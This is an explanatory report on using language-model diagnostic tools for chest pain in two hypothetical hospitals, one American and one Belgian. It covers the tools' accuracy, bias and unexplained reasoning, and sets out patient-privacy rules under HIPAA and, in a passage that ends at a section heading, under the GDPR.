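# Deploying language-model diagnostic systems: bias, unexplained reasoning and patient privacy under HIPAA and the GDPR

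## What a language-model diagnostic system does, and the three obstacles to its use

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to an input, called a prompt. A diagnostic system built on an LLM takes a clinical note or a conversation with a patient and lists the diseases that might explain it, usually with the most likely first. Doctors call this list a differential diagnosis. Programs that propose diagnoses date back to the 1950s, but the early ones mostly relied on hand-written rules or statistics about symptoms, whereas a language model accepts the note as the nurse or doctor wrote it. Three obstacles hold back the use of these systems in ordinary care. Their answers may be worse for some groups of patients than for others, nobody can inspect the reasoning behind them, and privacy law restricts what a hospital may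 do with the records the systems need.

Two hypothetical hospitals, one in the United States and one in Belgium, each want a tool that reads the emergency notes of adults with chest pain and gives the doctor on duty a ranked list of diagnoses. Chest pain is a hard test for such a tool because its causes range from a strained muscle or acid reflux to conditions that can kill within hours, such as a heart attack, a clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism) or a tear in the wall of the aorta (aortic dissection). Either hospital could rent a commercial model over the internet, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the model's internal numbers, and run it on its own computers.

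### From a note to a ranked list

The model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token across a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the errors. The developer then trains it to follow instructions. A developer may also fine-tune the model by training it again on a smaller, specialised set of text, such as hospital notes. When the model receives a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

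For the chest-pain tool, hospital software would collect the note and add an instruction before it, such as to list the five most likely diagnoses in order. The model would generate an answer, often after a long stretch of intermediate working, and the software would show the doctor only the list. The model produces the order of the list, and any percentage printed beside a diagnosis, by the same token-by-token prediction that produces the wording. No step has to look up how common each disease is or calculate the chance that this patient has it. Because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness, the same note can also produce a different list on a second run.

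In a conversation, the software adds each patient reply to the prompt, and the model generates another question or, eventually, a diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO extends this loop to medical tests. According to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, one underlying model plays five doctors in turn. The first ranks the three most likely diseases and updates the ranking as results arrive, the second chooses up to three tests per round, and the third argues against whatever diagnosis the others favour. The last two monitor cost and check the work. In one test case, a patient had weak legs, repeated falls, bruises and bleeding gums. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for nerve disease and ended with a vague mixture of causes. MAI-DxO identified a past gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, proposed scurvy and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

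### Three kinds of product

The same model can be built into products that differ in who reads the answer. A tool for clinicians, which is what the two hospitals want, shows its list of possible diagnoses to a professional who can examine the patient and disregard the list. Clinics in Kenya have tested such a tool in a live trial. Other systems, such as Google's research system AMIE, interview patients by text within a clinic and leave the clinician to review what they propose. Consumer chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, answer people at home with no clinician in between.

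Consumer products are the hardest to assess. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, notes that chatbots are difficult to evaluate as medical devices because they answer laypeople in variable free text. Bontrup tested 16 models that instead assign a probability to each of a fixed set of urgency levels. The best were right on 72.1% of synthetic cases and agreed with an existing triage algorithm on 56.1% of 10,000 real ones, which is too low for them to replace that algorithm. Consumers also want to know whether to seek help now, whereas hospital doctors want to know which disease to look for.

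### Where patient data meets the model

Patient data can reach a model at four points, and the legal questions differ from one to the next.

Patient records change the model itself during training or fine-tuning. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open-weight model on 113,814 emergency encounters from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A hospital that only rents a finished model can skip this step.

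Every use of the tool sends it a patient's details, and even a short triage entry is revealing. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), lists the triage details for an experiment at Beth Israel Deaconess: sex, age, main complaint, the nurse's note, urgency level, means of arrival and vital signs. To trace faults or detect misuse, the software may then log the prompt and the answer on the vendor's servers, the hospital's or both, where they can remain for years after the visit.

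Evaluation is the easiest use of patient records to overlook. Someone has to find out what the patient turned out to have before they can tell whether a tool was right. In the Boston experiment, two doctors read each patient's entire record, including later visits. Automated grading can add another model. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the models under test on their own machines, but used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 to compare each answer with the patient's discharge diagnosis. They, too, used de-identified records from MIMIC-IV. A hospital that tested a tool this way on its own live records would have to account for the grader's access to patient data as well as the tool's.

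### What the accuracy figures mean

In an invented example, 1,000 adults with chest pain come to the American hospital, and 100 of them have a cause that needs immediate treatment. The tool flags some patients as likely to have such a cause and clears the others.

| | Time-critical cause | Other cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the patient | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Tool clears the patient | 20 | 810 | 830 |
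| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%. A doctor looking at a flag wants the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Here it is 80 of 170, or 47%, so more than half the flags are false alarms. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who don't have the disease, is 810 of 830, or 97.6%. That figure is high partly because only 10% of the patients have the disease. A tool that cleared everybody would have a negative predictive value of 90% but miss all 100 patients with the disease.

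Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If only 50 of 1,000 patients at the Belgian hospital are time-critical cases, the same tool with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 40 of those 50 and 95 other patients, and its positive predictive value drops to 30%.

Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Among patients the tool gives a 20% chance of having had a heart attack, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have had one. If the tool printed "90% likely" beside each of its 170 flags, its sensitivity would still be 80%, but its calibration would be very poor, because only 47% of the flagged patients were ill.

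Someone must set a rule for when a ranked list of diagnoses flags a patient. If any mention of a heart attack among five diagnoses counts as a flag, a tool that lists heart attack for every patient will have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. Published figures for ranked lists often count a case as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere on the list, with no penalty for the wrong ones.

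### How capable the models are in 2026

The best-known comparison with doctors, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* on 30 April 2026. It reports six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series, five with o1-preview and the last with o1. Most of the doctors' results came from earlier studies that had used the same cases.

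| Task | Cases | Model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published puzzle cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 143 | Right diagnosis on the list in 78.3%, in first place in 52% | On 70 of the cases, exact or very close in 88.6%, against 72.9% for the older GPT-4 |
| Written reasoning on teaching cases | 20 | Perfect score on 78 of 80 answers | GPT-4 47 of 80, senior doctors 28 of 80, doctors in training 16 of 72 |
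| Decisions on treatment and next steps | 5 | Median score 89% | GPT-4 42%, doctors with GPT-4 41%, doctors with their usual resources 34% |
| Diagnostic cases never made public | 6 | Median score 97% | GPT-4 92%, doctors with GPT-4 76%, doctors without it 74% |
| Estimating probabilities before and after a test | 5 | About level with GPT-4; far closer to the reference after a test for cardiac ischaemia | 553 clinicians, whose estimates varied much more |
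| Real emergency patients, at triage | 76 | Exact or very close diagnosis in 67.1% | Two senior doctors, 55.3% and 50.0% |

The emergency experiment is the most relevant to the two hospitals. The model and two senior internists received the same text from the record at three moments: triage, assessment by the emergency doctor, and admission. Each gave up to five diagnoses, and two other doctors graded the lists without knowing the source of each. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. At admission the model scored 81.6%, against 78.9% and 69.7% for the internists, and the differences were no longer statistically significant.

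The model's lead is real but narrower than headlines suggest. At triage, it was 51 patients to 42 and 38 for the two internists, who worked from text on a task that emergency doctors do in person. On the "cannot-miss" diagnoses in the teaching cases, which matter most in chest pain, the model did not significantly beat GPT-4 or the doctors. Its advantage over doctors on the unpublished cases was not significant either. However, the paper tested o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, so the results are for a two-year-old model and may understate what current ones can do.

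Newer systems have done better on difficult diagnostic cases. Microsoft reported in October 2026 that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 such cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 36% for doctors who could look things up. The doctors were generalists, as Revell (2026) notes in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. Such cases involve rare diseases and are written up after the diagnosis is known.

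Models look weaker when tested on ordinary patient records. Wu and colleagues turned 9,302 real chest-pain encounters into an exercise in which a model starts from the triage record, orders tests one at a time and decides when to stop. They ran ten open-weight models on 400 of the cases. The best was right on about half, and the models missed between 24% and 45% of time-critical diagnoses. A typical error was to rule out a cardiac cause from one normal result for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, when the record held three measurements. All the models did better when given the full record, which is closer to what the two hospitals plan, but in 45% of the failed cases the same model also failed with the full record. Four emergency physicians in China, working from translated cases, missed 33.6% of time-critical diagnoses. That figure is a weak basis for comparison because each doctor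 saw different patients in an unfamiliar setting.

Li and colleagues also tested commercial models, and their results show the same trade-off as the table of 1,000 patients. On six time-critical conditions, a clinician reading the records reached 78% sensitivity with a positive predictive value of 44%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 85% sensitivity, but only about a quarter of its alarms matched a recorded diagnosis. Li and colleagues' own fine-tuned small model had a lower sensitivity, 54%, but 78% of its alarms were correct. Some of the "false" alarms may have been sound suspicions that doctors later ruled out, because the reference lists only the diagnoses finally coded for billing.

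All three studies of real records included only patients admitted to the same Boston hospital. In Wu and colleagues' cohort, 16 to 19% of patients had a time-critical main diagnosis. The share is almost certainly lower among everyone who arrives with chest pain, so a positive predictive value measured on those records would be too high for that wider group.

### How many doctors use them

The most often quoted figure, that 81% of American doctors use AI, comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 physicians in January and February. Ashoo (2026) explains in *Disclosure Without Control* that the 81% combines the 72% who had taken up at least one of 17 listed uses with the 9% who were unsure which ones their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%. Only 17% reported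 assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The question did not separate language models from other kinds of AI, so at most 17% reported using a tool like the two hospitals'. Patients notice little of this AI use. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey that Ashoo cites, 16% said that a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% did not know.

### The three obstacles

Bias, privacy and unexplained reasoning recur throughout the research on medical language models. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* (2025) found that bias and fairness were the most common concern, the subject of seven of its 27 studies. The three are different kinds of problem, so a hospital needs a different remedy for each.

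Bias is a systematic difference between groups of patients in the quality or content of the model's answers, one that their medical condition does not justify. It can arise when the training text rarely describes some groups, or describes them in ways that reflect past habits of care. A hospital about to buy a tool first faces a lack of evidence about bias. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, observed that the *Science* paper does not analyse whether errors cluster among elderly patients, people who do not speak English or those with unusual symptoms. Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell with patients' age in every system they tested. In the chest-pain cohort of Wu and colleagues, a fifth of patients had arrived with a complaint other than chest pain, such as breathlessness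 or weakness. A test set chosen by the words "chest pain" at triage would have left out these patients, and such complaints are more common in women, diabetics and older people. Correcting a known bias is also a technical problem.

The unexplained reasoning is a technical limit. A model computes its answer through arithmetic on billions of parameters, and no one can yet tell from them, case by case, why pulmonary embolism came third on the list and not first. The model can generate reasons on request, but these are also generated text and may not reflect what produced the answer. Commercial secrecy makes the problem worse. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a rival project to build an open European model, objected that nobody outside OpenAI can fully audit o1, whose training data is a trade secret. An open-weight model removes some of the secrecy, but its arithmetic is just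 as hard to interpret.

Privacy is a legal obstacle. It was the only one of ten factors in the AMA survey on which more doctors expected AI to do harm than good, and 71% were concerned about patient privacy with tools that their institution had not provided, against 42% for tools that it had. The American hospital falls under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, and the Belgian one under the GDPR, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Neither law forbids a hospital to use a language model, but both allow it to handle identifiable records only on certain conditions, which it must meet separately for training, prompts, logs and evaluation. Privacy is also a technical problem, because a model can retain passages of its training text and later reproduce them, and a contract does not prevent that.

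## Using patient records lawfully under HIPAA

Congress passed HIPAA in 1996, mainly as an insurance law. *Explaining HIPAA* (Rijo, 2026) gives its first aims as letting workers keep their cover between jobs, standardising electronic billing and reducing fraud. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) later wrote the privacy rules on Congress's instruction. The Privacy Rule controls who may use and disclose patient information, the Security Rule controls how organisations protect it in electronic form, and the Breach Notification Rule sets out what they must do after a breach. HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces all three, and patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself.

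### Whom HIPAA binds and what it protects

HIPAA binds health insurers, clearinghouses (companies that convert billing data from one format to another) and any provider that bills electronically, including nearly every American hospital. The regulations call these covered entities. HIPAA also binds their business associates, the contractors that create, receive, store or transmit patient information on their behalf. A company that hosts a language model for a covered hospital becomes a business associate once it receives identifiable patient notes, even if none of its staff reads them. So do its subcontractors if they handle the notes.

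Protected health information (PHI) is information about a person's health, care or payment for care that a covered entity or its business associate holds and that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. Information can be PHI even without a name. A note about a 93-year-old man who collapsed at the ferry terminal on 4 March may be PHI, because someone who was there could work out who he is. Whether information is PHI also depends on who holds it. A troponin result in the hospital's records is PHI, but a copy in an app that the patient chose and that has no link to the hospital is not.

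### What permits each use

The Privacy Rule forbids any use or disclosure of PHI unless the patient authorises it in writing or one of the rule's provisions allows it. Hospitals most often use the provision that lets them handle PHI for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without asking the patient.

Training is the hardest of the four uses to fit under a HIPAA permission. Suppose the American hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own chest-pain notes, on its own computers, for its own emergency department. The closest permission is health care operations, a defined list of activities that includes quality assessment and improvement. The list does not mention training a model, so the hospital would be relying on an interpretation. That interpretation is fairly strong while the tool serves only the hospital's own patients. It fails if the main purpose is to produce knowledge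 that applies elsewhere, because the definition excludes studies with that aim and the work counts as research.

Research on PHI needs either each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from an institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people, or a privacy board. Authorisation is rarely practical for training, because no hospital could collect signatures for a set of records as large as the one Li and colleagues used. A board can grant a waiver only if it finds that the use poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy, and that the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver or without the PHI. To show minimal risk, the researchers need a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible and a written assurance that they will not reuse the data. Destroying identifiers is harder with a language model, because deleting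 the training files does not delete any passages the model has memorised.

A limited data set is often easier to obtain than a waiver. The hospital removes names, street addresses, phone numbers, record numbers and other direct identifiers but keeps dates, ages, towns and postcodes. It may then share the records for research, public health or health care operations if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. A limited data set is still PHI, so the other HIPAA rules still apply.

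Prompts are the simplest case. A doctor who sends a patient's note to the tool for help treating that patient needs no authorisation, because the purpose is treatment. The hospital must still decide how much of the record to send, because the minimum-necessary rule requires an organisation to limit the PHI it uses, discloses or requests to what the purpose reasonably requires. The rule exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, and requests by one, so a cardiologist can ask another hospital for a patient's whole chart. A model vendor is not normally a health care provider, so the hospital should not rely on this exemption when it sends the vendor a prompt.

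In practice this is a small burden, because the hospital can write one policy for all routine prompts and need not review each one. For the chest-pain tool, the policy might allow age, sex, vital signs, the triage note, test results and relevant history, and leave out the patient's name, address and insurance number. The policy could allow the full chart if the hospital can justify it. Some evidence supports this, since the models that Wu and colleagues tested did better with the full record.

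HIPAA doesn't separately authorize logs of prompts and answers, so whether a hospital may keep them depends on its purpose. It can keep them to trace a faulty suggestion as part of quality improvement. HIPAA sets no maximum period for keeping PHI. Patients may also have a right to see a log, because their right of access covers records the hospital uses to make decisions about them. A ranked list that led a doctor to order a scan arguably qualifies, even if the only copy is on a vendor's server.

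Evaluation usually counts as health care operations. A hospital that runs the tool on last year's notes to decide whether to buy it is trying to improve its own care. If it designs the study to establish how well such tools work in general, it is doing research and needs an authorisation, a waiver or one of the reduced forms of data. The primary purpose determines which rules apply, so a hospital that did a real quality check can still publish the results. The treatment exception does not cover evaluation, so a hospital that copied the Boston emergency experiment under health care operations would have to explain why its graders needed each patient's entire record. If it used an outside company's model as an automated grader, it would need a contract with that company too.

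### What the contract with the vendor must settle

Before a vendor receives any PHI, the hospital must have a business associate agreement with it. A doctor who pastes an identifiable note into a personal chatbot account breaks the Privacy Rule by disclosing PHI to a company without such an agreement. This may partly explain why doctors in the American Medical Association's survey worried more about tools their institution had not provided. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers needs no agreement with the model's developer, because the developer never receives the data. It does need one with any contractor who maintains those computers and can see the notes.

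HIPAA sets much of the content of the business associate agreement between a hospital and its vendor. The vendor must use protected health information (PHI) only as the agreement permits or the law requires, follow the Security Rule, report breaches and help the hospital answer patients' requests for their records. When the agreement ends, the vendor must return or destroy the PHI if feasible. If the product is a language model, the hospital should also expressly settle four matters that these standard terms leave open.

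| Matter | Why the standard terms are not enough | A cautious position for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Training on prompts | Broad words such as "improve our services" may let the vendor claim a right to train | Forbid training on prompts, answers and logs, or allow it only for a model reserved for this hospital |
| Retention | HIPAA sets no time limit, and vendors may keep prompts to detect misuse | Have the vendor keep nothing, or delete after a fixed number of days, while the hospital keeps its own log |
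| Subcontractors | The tool's developer may rent its model from a second company, which rents computers from a third | Require a list of every company that receives PHI, and the same limits for each |
| De-identification | Once the vendor has de-identified the data, HIPAA no longer limits what it does with them | Refuse the right, or specify the method, the purpose and the recipients |

The hospital signs a business associate agreement only with the company it deals with directly. That company must sign one with its subcontractors, and they must sign one with theirs. The hospital's agreement should also shorten the time for reporting a breach, because HIPAA gives a business associate up to 60 days after discovery to tell the hospital.

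### When a vendor wants to train its own product

It is disputed whether a vendor of a diagnostic tool may train on hospitals' notes without first de-identifying them. As a hospital's business associate, the vendor may generally use protected health information (PHI) only in ways the hospital itself could. The contract can also let the vendor use PHI for its own "proper management and administration" and for data aggregation, which means combining PHI from several hospitals for analyses that relate to those hospitals' operations.

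A vendor can argue that HIPAA's permission for "management and administration" or its permission for data aggregation allows it to train a model on hospitals' patient records. A software company has to improve its product to stay in business, and a model trained on notes from fifty hospitals could give all fifty a better tool. But "management and administration" more naturally describes running a company than developing a new product to sell. Data aggregation has to relate to the operations of the hospitals that supplied the data, and the vendor would also be selling the model to hospitals that supplied none. The vendor's case is therefore strongest for a model that only the contributing hospital uses, and weakest for a general commercial product.

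HIPAA also forbids hospitals to sell PHI without the patients' authorisation, even if the payment is indirect. A hospital that gets a lower licence fee for letting a vendor train on its PHI might therefore be selling it, although the rule has exceptions, including one for some research.

American courts have not resolved the question. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, a patient sued after the University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google several years of patient records to develop predictive software. The medical centre had removed names but left in dates of service and free-text notes. In 2023 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the patient had not shown a concrete injury, so it did not rule on whether the transfer was lawful.

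Vendors can avoid the dispute by de-identifying the data first, but only if their business associate agreement with the hospital allows it. They need this permission because de-identifying PHI is itself a use of PHI, as HHS has explained in guidance on companies that exchange health records. The vendor can then use the de-identified data for any purpose that other laws permit.

### The two standards for de-identified data

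The Privacy Rule offers two ways to turn PHI into data that HIPAA no longer covers. The first, Safe Harbor, is a checklist. The hospital must remove these 18 identifiers of the patient, and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

1. Names
2. All geographic units smaller than a state, including street address, city, county, precinct and postcode (with an exception for the first three digits of the postcode)
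3. All elements of dates except the year, for dates directly related to the person, such as birth, admission, discharge and death, and all ages over 89
4. Telephone numbers
5. Fax numbers
6. Email addresses
7. Social Security numbers
8. Medical record numbers
9. Health plan beneficiary numbers
10. Account numbers
11. Certificate and licence numbers
12. Vehicle identifiers and serial numbers, including number plates
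13. Device identifiers and serial numbers
14. Web addresses (URLs)
15. Internet protocol (IP) addresses
16. Biometric identifiers, including fingerprints and voiceprints
17. Full-face photographs and comparable images
18. Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information, alone or combined with other information, to identify a patient.

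When it de-identifies records, the hospital may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area covered by all postcodes starting with those digits, according to current census data. Otherwise it must change the three digits to 000. The Boston postcode 02115 becomes 021, and the one for Yellowstone National Park becomes 000. The hospital may group all patients over 89 into a single category of "90 or older", but it must remove any date, including a year, that would reveal such an age. It may also give each record a code to re-identify the patient later, provided that the code is not derived from information about the patient and the hospital does not disclose how it links codes to patients.

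Suppose a triage note describes Margaret Doyle, a 93-year-old former mayor of her town, who came in on 4 March 2026 with chest pain since dinner. It also records the serial number of her pacemaker. After Safe Harbor de-identification, the note describes a patient aged 90 or older with a pacemaker, who came in during 2026 with chest pain since dinner. Her former job must be removed because few people have held it. Her sex, ethnicity and diagnoses could have stayed because they are not on Safe Harbor's list of identifiers.

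Safe Harbor is harder to apply to notes than to tables, because identifiers can appear anywhere in a sentence and the software that searches for them misses some. It also removes exact dates, which matter in chest pain because doctors look at how troponin changes over hours. MIMIC-IV shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, which hides the real dates but preserves the intervals. Safe Harbor also removes exact ages over 89 and local geography, which weakens tests for bias against the oldest patients and people in particular areas.

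Under the second standard, expert determination, a person with appropriate knowledge of accepted statistical and scientific methods must determine that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results behind the conclusion. HHS has set no numerical threshold for "very small" and does not license experts. Because the test concerns the anticipated recipient, an expert might approve a set of notes for a research team on a locked server and reject the same set for publication. Expert determination can let the hospital keep real dates or smaller geographic areas, but it relies on one person's judgement instead of a checklist.

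### Security: the rule in force and the delayed proposal

The Security Rule applies to PHI in electronic form, including the hospital's training files, prompts and logs. It requires the hospital and its business associates to analyse the risks to that information and to adopt administrative, physical and technical safeguards, such as access limits and records of who opened which files. Some measures are "required" and others, such as encryption of stored data, are "addressable". An organisation must adopt an addressable measure if it is reasonable and appropriate. If it is not, the organisation must document why and adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. The current rule does not mention AI, but a hospital that added a language model and left it out of its risk analysis would be in breach.

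In January 2025 HHS proposed tightening the HIPAA Security Rule. The proposal would remove most of the distinction between required and addressable measures, require encryption and multi-factor login with limited exceptions, and require an inventory of the technology that handles electronic PHI. HHS wrote that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in AI training data, and in prediction models and algorithm data that a covered organisation maintains. It also expected organisations to include AI tools in their inventories and risk analyses, and to consider what PHI each tool can access and who receives its output.

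HHS has not finalised its proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule, although several compliance websites describe them as a final rule. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments and had planned a final version for May 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. In July 2026 the federal regulatory agenda moved the date to July 2027 and listed the project as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) still considers a final rule likely in some form. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, predicts in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) that HHS will keep only the less controversial measures that reduce risk most. If HHS meets the new date and keeps the 240 days it proposed between publication and compliance,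 hospitals would have to comply from about March 2028.

### The Privacy Rule changes of November 2026

The Privacy Rule, by contrast, has just changed. HHS published the amendments in the *Federal Register* on 19 November 2026, and they take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress of 3 December 2026. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that organisations then have 180 days to comply, and *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) gives the deadline as 19 July 2027.

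The amendments mostly concern patients' access to their records and the coordination of care. A hospital will have to answer a patient's request for records as soon as practicable and within 15 calendar days, down from 30. It can take one extension of up to 30 days if it explains the delay in writing within the first 15. It cannot charge patients for viewing or downloading their electronic records through a portal or an app. Hospitals may disclose PHI without authorisation to social services agencies, community organisations and home-care providers to coordinate an individual's care.

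For the chest-pain tool, the shorter deadline matters most in the vendor contract. If the tool's answers form part of the patient's record and the vendor stores them, the vendor must be able to deliver them well within 15 days. Pennic reports an extended transition period for amending some existing vendor agreements, but a hospital negotiating a new agreement can include the new deadline in it.

The amendments also define a "personal health application", an app that the patient directs and that neither a covered entity nor its business associate manages. The patient's right of access includes delivery to such an app when the hospital can produce the records in the form the app needs, according to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026). Patients want this because their records can be spread across many portals. Kristen Valdes,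 who runs the health-records company b.well Connected Health, told a conference in November that she had dealt with more than 40 patient portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease.

In June 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down most of a 2024 Privacy Rule amendment on reproductive health care, as HHS records on its *Regulatory Initiatives* page. A hospital that reuses a policy or contract template from 2024 should check it for terms based on the provisions the court struck down.

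### Where HIPAA stops

HIPAA stops protecting a record once it reaches an app that works for the patient alone. For example, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, American users could connect their medical records to it through b.well. If a patient of the American hospital connects the chest-pain note, the hospital's disclosure is lawful because the patient asked for it. OpenAI is not the hospital's business associate in that exchange, so HIPAA does not restrict how it stores or uses the note. If the hospital also puts the note into OpenAI's product for hospitals under a business associate agreement, HIPAA protects that copy but not the one the patient connected.

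When it launched ChatGPT Health, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on conversations there. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks such a promise, because the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. In July 2026 the FTC and several states brought a case against the telehealth company Hims & Hers over its privacy practices.

The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records to notify affected customers, the FTC and sometimes the media after a breach. The FTC's *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021) interpreted the rule broadly. Under that interpretation, an app was covered if it could draw information from more than one source, such as the user and a fitness tracker, and sharing health data without the user's authorisation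 counted as a breach, even if no hacker was involved. The FTC has since withdrawn the statement, partly because a 2024 amendment to the rule had superseded it, according to its *Rescission of Policy Statement*. The amendment adopted much the same interpretation, so the rule still applies to health apps. A chatbot that combines a patient's connected records with what the patient types would appear to be covered. However, the rule mainly governs what a company does after a breach, and it has no equivalent of HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule or business associate agreement.

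State laws fill part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires a company to get consent before collecting health data beyond what it needs to provide the requested service, and it lets consumers sue. California extends its medical confidentiality law to some apps that store medical information for consumers. As Horowitz (2026) describes in *Who oversees digital health?*, federal agencies divide the oversight of digital health tools, and states add their own rules. State rules can also bind the American hospital, because HIPAA does not override state laws that protect patients' privacy more strongly. Separate federal rules restrict records from addiction treatment programmes. Such records might reach the chest-pain tool through the chart of a patient whose pain follows cocaine use.

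Congress may extend federal protection to consumer health data. In August 2026 a Senate committee advanced a bill that would create HIPAA-like rules for data from health apps and wearable devices (Johnson, 2026, *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*). The bill then still needed a vote of the full Senate.

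## Using patient records lawfully under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles personal data in the European Union, and to companies elsewhere that offer services to people there, whereas HIPAA binds only certain organisations. The Belgian hospital, the company that hosts its model and a consumer app that holds a copy of a patient's record must therefore all comply with the GDPR. National regulators enforce it and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Patients can also sue for compensation, which HIPAA does not allow.

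### Personal data, controllers and processors

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, the hospital must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the technology available. The GDPR has no checklist like HIPAA's Safe Harbor, so a note stripped of the 18 Safe Harbor identifiers may still be personal data.

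Replacing names with reversible codes produces pseudonymised data, which normally remains personal data under the GDPR. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. The MIMIC-IV records from Boston, which count as de-identified under HIPAA, would not automatically count as anonymous in Belgium, because a code still links each patient's notes, tests and visits. Someone who knew a few facts about a patient might be able to find the rest of that patient's record. The GDPR does not cover people who have died, whereas HIPAA protects a record for 50 years after death, but national law and medical secrecy give the dead some protection.

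A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The Belgian hospital is the controller for its chest-pain tool, and a vendor that runs the model for it is normally a processor. The two need a written contract much like a business associate agreement. The vendor may use the notes only as the hospital instructs and needs the hospital's permission to bring in subcontractors.

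A vendor that trains its own product on the notes becomes a controller for that use, because it has chosen the purpose. It needs its own legal justification, and the hospital needs one for handing over the notes. American vendors can argue that HIPAA permits such training as "proper management and administration", but the GDPR has no such clause for processors.

### A legal basis and an exception

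Using health data requires two justifications. Article 6 requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Article 9 also prohibits the use of special category data, which includes data on health, ethnicity and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed that the exception for medical care does not replace the Article 6 basis. The case concerned a German medical service that had assessed its own employee's fitness for work.

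Article 6 lists six lawful bases for processing personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interest. A controller that relies on legitimate interest must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the person's interests do not outweigh it. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so a public hospital in Belgium would usually rely on a public-interest task or a legal obligation, while a private one could also claim a legitimate interest.

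Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists the exceptions to the ban on special category data. Four of them matter most for a diagnostic tool:

- Care and diagnosis, which also covers the management of health services. A professional bound by secrecy must handle the data or be responsible for it.
- Public health, including the quality and safety of care and of medical devices. A manufacturer that has to investigate faults in its device can rely on this exception, if EU or national law provides for the work.
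- Scientific research, again with a foundation in EU or national law, and with safeguards such as coded data wherever coded data is enough.
- Explicit consent, which the patient must give freely and can withdraw at any time. A patient with chest pain in an emergency department is in a poor position to give it freely.

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, has its own exception for bias testing. The EU amended that exception in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*.

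Article 9 also lets each country add conditions for health data. Belgium's data protection act of 2018 requires the hospital to list the categories of staff who can see health data, keep that list ready for the regulator, and make sure those staff have a duty of confidentiality. A developer that sells the same tool in Belgium, France and Germany has to check three sets of national rules.

### The four uses at the Belgian hospital

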